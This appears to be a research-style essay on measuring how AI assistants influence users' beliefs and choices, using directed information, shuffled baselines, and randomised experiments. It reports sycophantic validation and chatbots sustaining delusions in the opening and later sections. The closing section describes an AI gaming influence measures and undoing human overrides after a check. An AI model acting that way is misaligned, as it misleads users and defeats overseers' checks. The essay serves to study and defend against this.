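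The most common mechanism of reality distortion was sycophantic validation, in which the AI enthusiastically agreed with what the user already believed. Users sought this agreement and built on it, and most of these conversations escalated. In these cases the AI resembles the anticipating AI more than the persuading one. It gives users the answer they hope for, so their wishes share a lot of information with what it says. A measure based on that information would credit the users with the influence, even though they may come away badly misled.

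Some transcripts contained signs that the potential distortion had occurred, such as a user reporting an action based on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had drafted. Sharma and colleagues found such signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%, but found none for value judgements. They think these rates are probably lower bounds, because a user who regrets following advice may never return to say so. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them and expressed no regret, as one would expect if their views had changed along with their actions.

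Users' ratings don't solve the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. Ratings were also above average where there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where there were signs, often including regret, of distorted actions or value judgements. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

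These ratings matter because developers use human preferences to train assistants. An AI that learns which answers earn a thumbs-up is anticipating reactions, much as Friedrich's officials did, and those answers may be flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model, which predicts which responses people will prefer and so supplies a reward for training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each, and had the model pick the best. The responses it picked were disempowering about as often as the responses in general. On these prompts, training towards its preferences would not have encouraged such answers much or reliably discouraged them.

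## Measuring influence in logs and experiments

The values in bits for the approval example follow from assumed probabilities. For a real assistant, an analyst has to estimate these values from a log, and the estimates can be well above zero even if the human and the AI never influenced each other.

### Counting moves

The simplest way to estimate directed information is to replace the true probabilities in its formula with frequencies counted in the log. Tsur and colleagues recommend this method, called plug-in estimation, when each party has very few possible moves and the analyst knows how many earlier rounds matter.

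Chance patterns in a short log push the estimate of directed information upwards. Suppose the human and the AI each toss a fair coin in 1,000 rounds without any contact, so the true directed information is zero. An analyst who ignores earlier rounds will get about 0.0007 bits a round on average, which is harmless. Including both parties' moves from the previous three rounds raises the average estimate to about 0.1 bits. With five rounds it is about 0.77 bits, almost as high as the 0.806 bits in the approval example. Five earlier rounds and the current recommendation can combine in 2,048 ways, more than the number of rounds in the log. Most of the combinations that occur appear only once, and each of these seems to predict the human's choice perfectly.

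Too short a history causes a different error. If the human's choice still depends on what she did ten rounds ago and the analyst looks back only three, the analyst can credit the AI with information that her own older choices contain. Tsur and colleagues describe context-tree weighting, which averages predictions over many history lengths so the analyst doesn't have to pick one. More data also helps, but the error generally shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

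### Comparing two predictors

Almost no sentence in conversation occurs twice, so researchers estimate influence by comparing two predictors of one party's next move rather than by counting. The first predictor uses only that party's own history, and the second uses both parties' histories. The estimate in bits is the average increase, from the first predictor to the second, in the log₂ probability of the move that actually happened.

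Testing both predictors on new data removes most of the upward error from chance patterns, since memorising those patterns doesn't improve predictions on data the predictor hasn't seen. The estimate of the AI's influence can still be too high if the first predictor makes poor use of the human's own past, or too low if the second makes poor use of the AI's messages.

Neural estimators of directed information train networks to make this kind of comparison. Tsur and colleagues report that one of them, DINE, approaches the correct value as the amount of data grows, provided the statistical pattern of behaviour stays constant. Its accuracy is not guaranteed for a log of any particular length. Newer versions use transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers can use only the part of the history that fits in their context window. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025)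 points out that these versions therefore estimate transfer entropy over that window instead of full directed information.

### Shuffled baselines

To check whether an estimate could be due to chance, an analyst can shuffle the AI's moves among the rounds and recalculate the estimate many times. If the real estimate is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. In *Quantifying 'causality' in complex systems*, Abdul Razak and Jensen (2013) recommend a similar comparison with randomly generated data, after finding large errors in simulations where each variable had many possible states. They also advise testing several delays, because transfer entropy in their models was highest at the true delay between cause and effect.

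The size of a genuine flow is still hard to interpret. In one of their models, a variable can change only when a second variable permits it, which is on half of the steps. By their formula, the transfer entropy from the second variable to the first is 0.311 bits if the first uses half of its opportunities to change and 0.052 bits if it uses a tenth of them, even though permission is equally necessary in both cases. Similarly, a human who has to approve every change could seem to lose influence just because the AI proposes fewer changes.

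Shuffling can also mislead when behaviour changes over time. Suppose an AI recommends option 1 in 90% of rounds in January and 10% in February. A human who never sees the recommendations happens to choose option 1 at the same rates. Within each month, the recommendations carry no information about her choices. Over both months, her choices match 82% of the recommendations, and the mutual information is 0.320 bits. Shuffling the recommendations across both months lowers the match to 50%, which makes the 0.320 bits look like evidence of influence. Shuffling within each month leaves the match at about 82%, correctly suggesting that the AI had no influence.

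Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens with simulated agents that learn by trial and error. They paired agents from separate runs, so neither could have influenced the other. All the agents explored less as training went on, and this trend alone was enough to produce false positives in the usual test. The table shows how often each version of the test detected influence between these pairs. A sound test would detect it about 5% of the time.

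| Version of the test | Social dilemma game | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle over the whole run | 100% | 99.95% |
| Shift one agent's moves in time | 100% | 98.2% |
| Discard the period when exploration was falling | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Shuffle within blocks of training time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

Shuffling within blocks worked best, though its error rate rose to 9.80% in a version of the social dilemma with four learners. Ignoring small estimates would have been a poor substitute, because a cutoff high enough to remove every false alarm would also have removed 21.7% of the real links.

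Logs of people working with AI probably contain trends like these, since users get used to an assistant while its developers keep updating it. No kind of shuffling can rule out hidden common causes. If the human and the AI respond to the same evidence in each round, shuffling breaks their agreement just as it would if one were following the other.

### Predicting one speaker from another

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) applies the comparison of predictors to conversation. Its measure, semantic transfer entropy, uses an existing language model to calculate the probability of each token in one speaker's message, given the preceding text. The model then repeats the calculation with the other speaker's recent messages masked, so that it can't use them directly to predict the message. The score is the average drop in log₂ probability, in bits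 per token.

The first real dialogues tested were 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. The score was 1.70 bits per token from persuader to listener and 0.05 bits in the other direction. With two other language models, the scores were 1.70 against 0.11 bits and 2.61 against 0.12 bits. The direction therefore doesn't depend on the choice of model, but the size of the score does.

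The score had no detectable relationship with whether the listener donated. It was also lower in conversations where the persuader told a personal story, appealed to credibility, made a small initial request or explained how donating worked. When Goodall and colleagues analysed all the strategies together, only personal stories and logical appeals were clearly associated with lower scores. They suggest that such messages include self-contained material that does little to predict the reply. A yes-or-no question makes the reply easy to predict without persuading anyone, so an AI that changed people's minds with stories could score lower than one that asked many simple questions.

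In therapy, higher scores did go with lower-quality sessions. Goodall and colleagues studied 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, in which the therapist is supposed to draw out the client's own reasons for change. The score from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits per token in the 23 low-quality sessions and 0.76 bits in the 110 high-quality ones. This fits the idea that poor therapists direct their clients instead of following their lead. Scores from the other two language models differed in the same direction, although one difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

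Masking may disturb a language model's predictions. In a separate analysis of student essays, masking text instead of deleting it raised the information estimates by more than 5 bits per token. Goodall and colleagues argue that this error can't arise in their dialogue scores, because both calculations use text of the same length. Masking equally long but irrelevant messages would help check this.

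### Conversations with chatbots

The speakers in the persuasion and therapy dialogues were all human. Goodall and colleagues mention human-AI conversation only as a future application, and nobody appears to have published a semantic transfer entropy measure for it yet. In related work, *Evaluating Co-Creativity using Total Information Flow* (2024) proposes a score based on directed information for musicians improvising with an artificial partner. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) studies how 266 people and a language model influenced each other's opinions, but it compares treatment groups instead of measuring information flow.

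*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) is the closest analysis of real chatbot logs. Mehta and colleagues collected 390,447 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then compared two statistical models of these labels, one of which left out any influence of the chatbot's earlier messages on the person's later ones.

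Including this influence improved the fit, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988, where about 8 would have been statistically significant. Tsur and colleagues give a formula that converts this statistic into directed information for estimates based on counting. Applied here as a rough guide, it gives about 0.012 bits for each message the person wrote. The label on such a message has about 0.62 bits of entropy, so the chatbot's earlier messages reduced the uncertainty about the label by roughly 2%. Even an influence this small is easy to detect with about 181,000 messages from the human side.

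The chatbots could have done considerable harm even though the flow per message was small, because the comparison controls for the person's earlier messages, which the chatbot may already have influenced. Mehta and colleagues also found that a person's messages had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on the person lasted longer. The chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier messages contributed most to sustaining delusions. These findings are still predictive patterns, and a hidden cause such as a worsening illness could explain part of them. An experiment would settle the question, but deliberately reinforcing someone's delusions would be unethical.

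### Where in the chain to measure

Influence can be clear in someone's next action but almost invisible in later events. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (Dubnov, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated four-limbed walker. Each limb received messages about the forces the other limbs actually produced. Dubnov trained models to predict a limb's next command with and without these messages.

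After the walker lost a limb and its weak central control signal, the messages improved the prediction by an average of 2.276 bits per action. The standard deviation across repeated trainings of the predictors was 2.321 bits, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. A gain is unsurprising because the controller used the messages to calculate the commands, so the result mainly tests whether the method can detect a known link.

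Dubnov also tried to predict how far the walker would later stray from its path. The messages gave no such stable gain in this prediction, even though they seemed to help the walker. After the same failure, walkers whose limbs exchanged messages had an average late path error of 1.611, compared with 2.400 for walkers whose limbs sensed only their own forces. One likely reason the messages added little to the prediction is that the walker's position and speed already predict much of its later error, even if the messages helped to produce that position and speed.

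The signal also weakens with distance in the approval example. Suppose a project's success or failure matches the human's choice in only 60% of cases. The AI's recommendation then shares 0.806 bits with her choice but only 0.026 bits with the project's result. An analyst who looked only at results could easily miss that she almost always follows the AI.

Dubnov therefore recommends measuring information at the action that a message could change, and then intervening to test whether the change affects what matters.

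### An experiment with a deployed assistant

Some experiments on AI advice have already taken place in courts. Ben-Michael and Imai (2024) analysed a trial that randomised whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendations. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, they report that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from another randomised trial, in Utah. Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

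Withholding advice shows whether the advice changes decisions. To find out who steers the outcome, an experimenter would also need to vary what the advice says and the human's goals and overrides.

| What the experimenter sets | What the experimenter compares | What this identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the human sees the recommendation | Her agreement with shown and hidden recommendations | The effect of advice compared with no advice |
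| Which option the AI recommends | Her choices after each recommendation | Average causal effect and information flow from AI to human |
| Which goal the human pursues | The outcomes under each goal | Goal revelation and the rate of success |
| Whether she overrides the AI | The outcomes immediately and later | Her causal effect on the lasting outcome, and a minimum for her empowerment |

To withhold advice, the assistant calculates and records a recommendation without showing it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, warn that randomizing whether advice is shown for each decision gives biased results when people adapt to the advice. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with this problem. They propose assigning some people to receive advice throughout, some to receive none, and the rest to start or stop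 receiving it at random times.

Suppose people who have never seen an AI's advice agree with its hidden recommendation 80% of the time. Agreement is 90% the first time they see a recommendation and 97% after months of use. If the advice is then hidden, they still agree 86% of the time, because the AI has changed how they decide. The full effect of the advice is 17 percentage points, of which 10 are immediate and 7 come from habituation. An experimenter who randomly hid the advice on single decisions among long-term users would compare 97% with 86% and find an effect of only 11 points.

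The next step is to choose the AI's recommendation by coin toss in a small share of low-stakes decisions, such as a choice between two equally good file formats. The share is small because people might notice frequent random advice and stop following it. In the approval example, 100 such decisions would estimate the average causal effect of 0.94 to within about 0.07. Randomising works even if the AI normally recommends the same option every time, in which case the ordinary log would show a flow of zero. The analyst can use the same results to calculate the AI's empowerment over her choice, which is the flow under the mix of recommendations that maximises it.

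For the third step, the experimenter draws each participant's goal at random and pays her for achieving it, so the analyst can calculate her success rate and the log-based floor on goal revelation without guessing what she wanted. Some participants should work with an AI that knows their goal and others with one that doesn't. If outcomes follow the goal only when the AI knows it, the participants' own actions are contributing little. Testing for persuasion requires a separate group without assigned goals, because someone paid to pursue one option has a strong reason not to be talked into the other. In that group, the experimenter randomises which option the AI argues for.

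Finally, the experimenter tells participants to override the AI in randomly chosen rounds and accept its recommendation in others. The experimenter has to check the outcome immediately and again later, in case the AI undoes the override. These overrides give a lower bound on the human's empowerment, since some action the experimenter didn't try might work better. They also don't show whether the human would have noticed a reason to refuse. Testing that requires planting faulty proposals, as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

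### Rewarding a system for its own score

Tsur and colleagues describe how to train a source to maximise its estimated directed information. One network estimates this quantity while another learns to produce outputs that increase it. Engineers use this method to find the capacity of communication channels. An AI trained in the same way to maximise the directed information from its advice to a person's choices would learn to give whatever varied advice most influences those choices.

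Rewarding an AI for a low score wouldn't be safe either, because it can bring its measured flow to zero by always recommending the same option. If the reward were the flow from the human to the outcome, the AI could raise it by making something trivial, such as the colour of a button, depend on the human's every click.

A system can also learn to exploit errors in the estimate. An AI rewarded for seeming responsive could shift its behaviour in step with a predictable trend in the human's, and a test that shuffles the whole log would falsely indicate that the human was influencing the AI. Interventions are harder to exploit, but only while the AI can't tell which rounds are tests. An AI rewarded for letting overrides last until the second check could wait until after that check to undo them.
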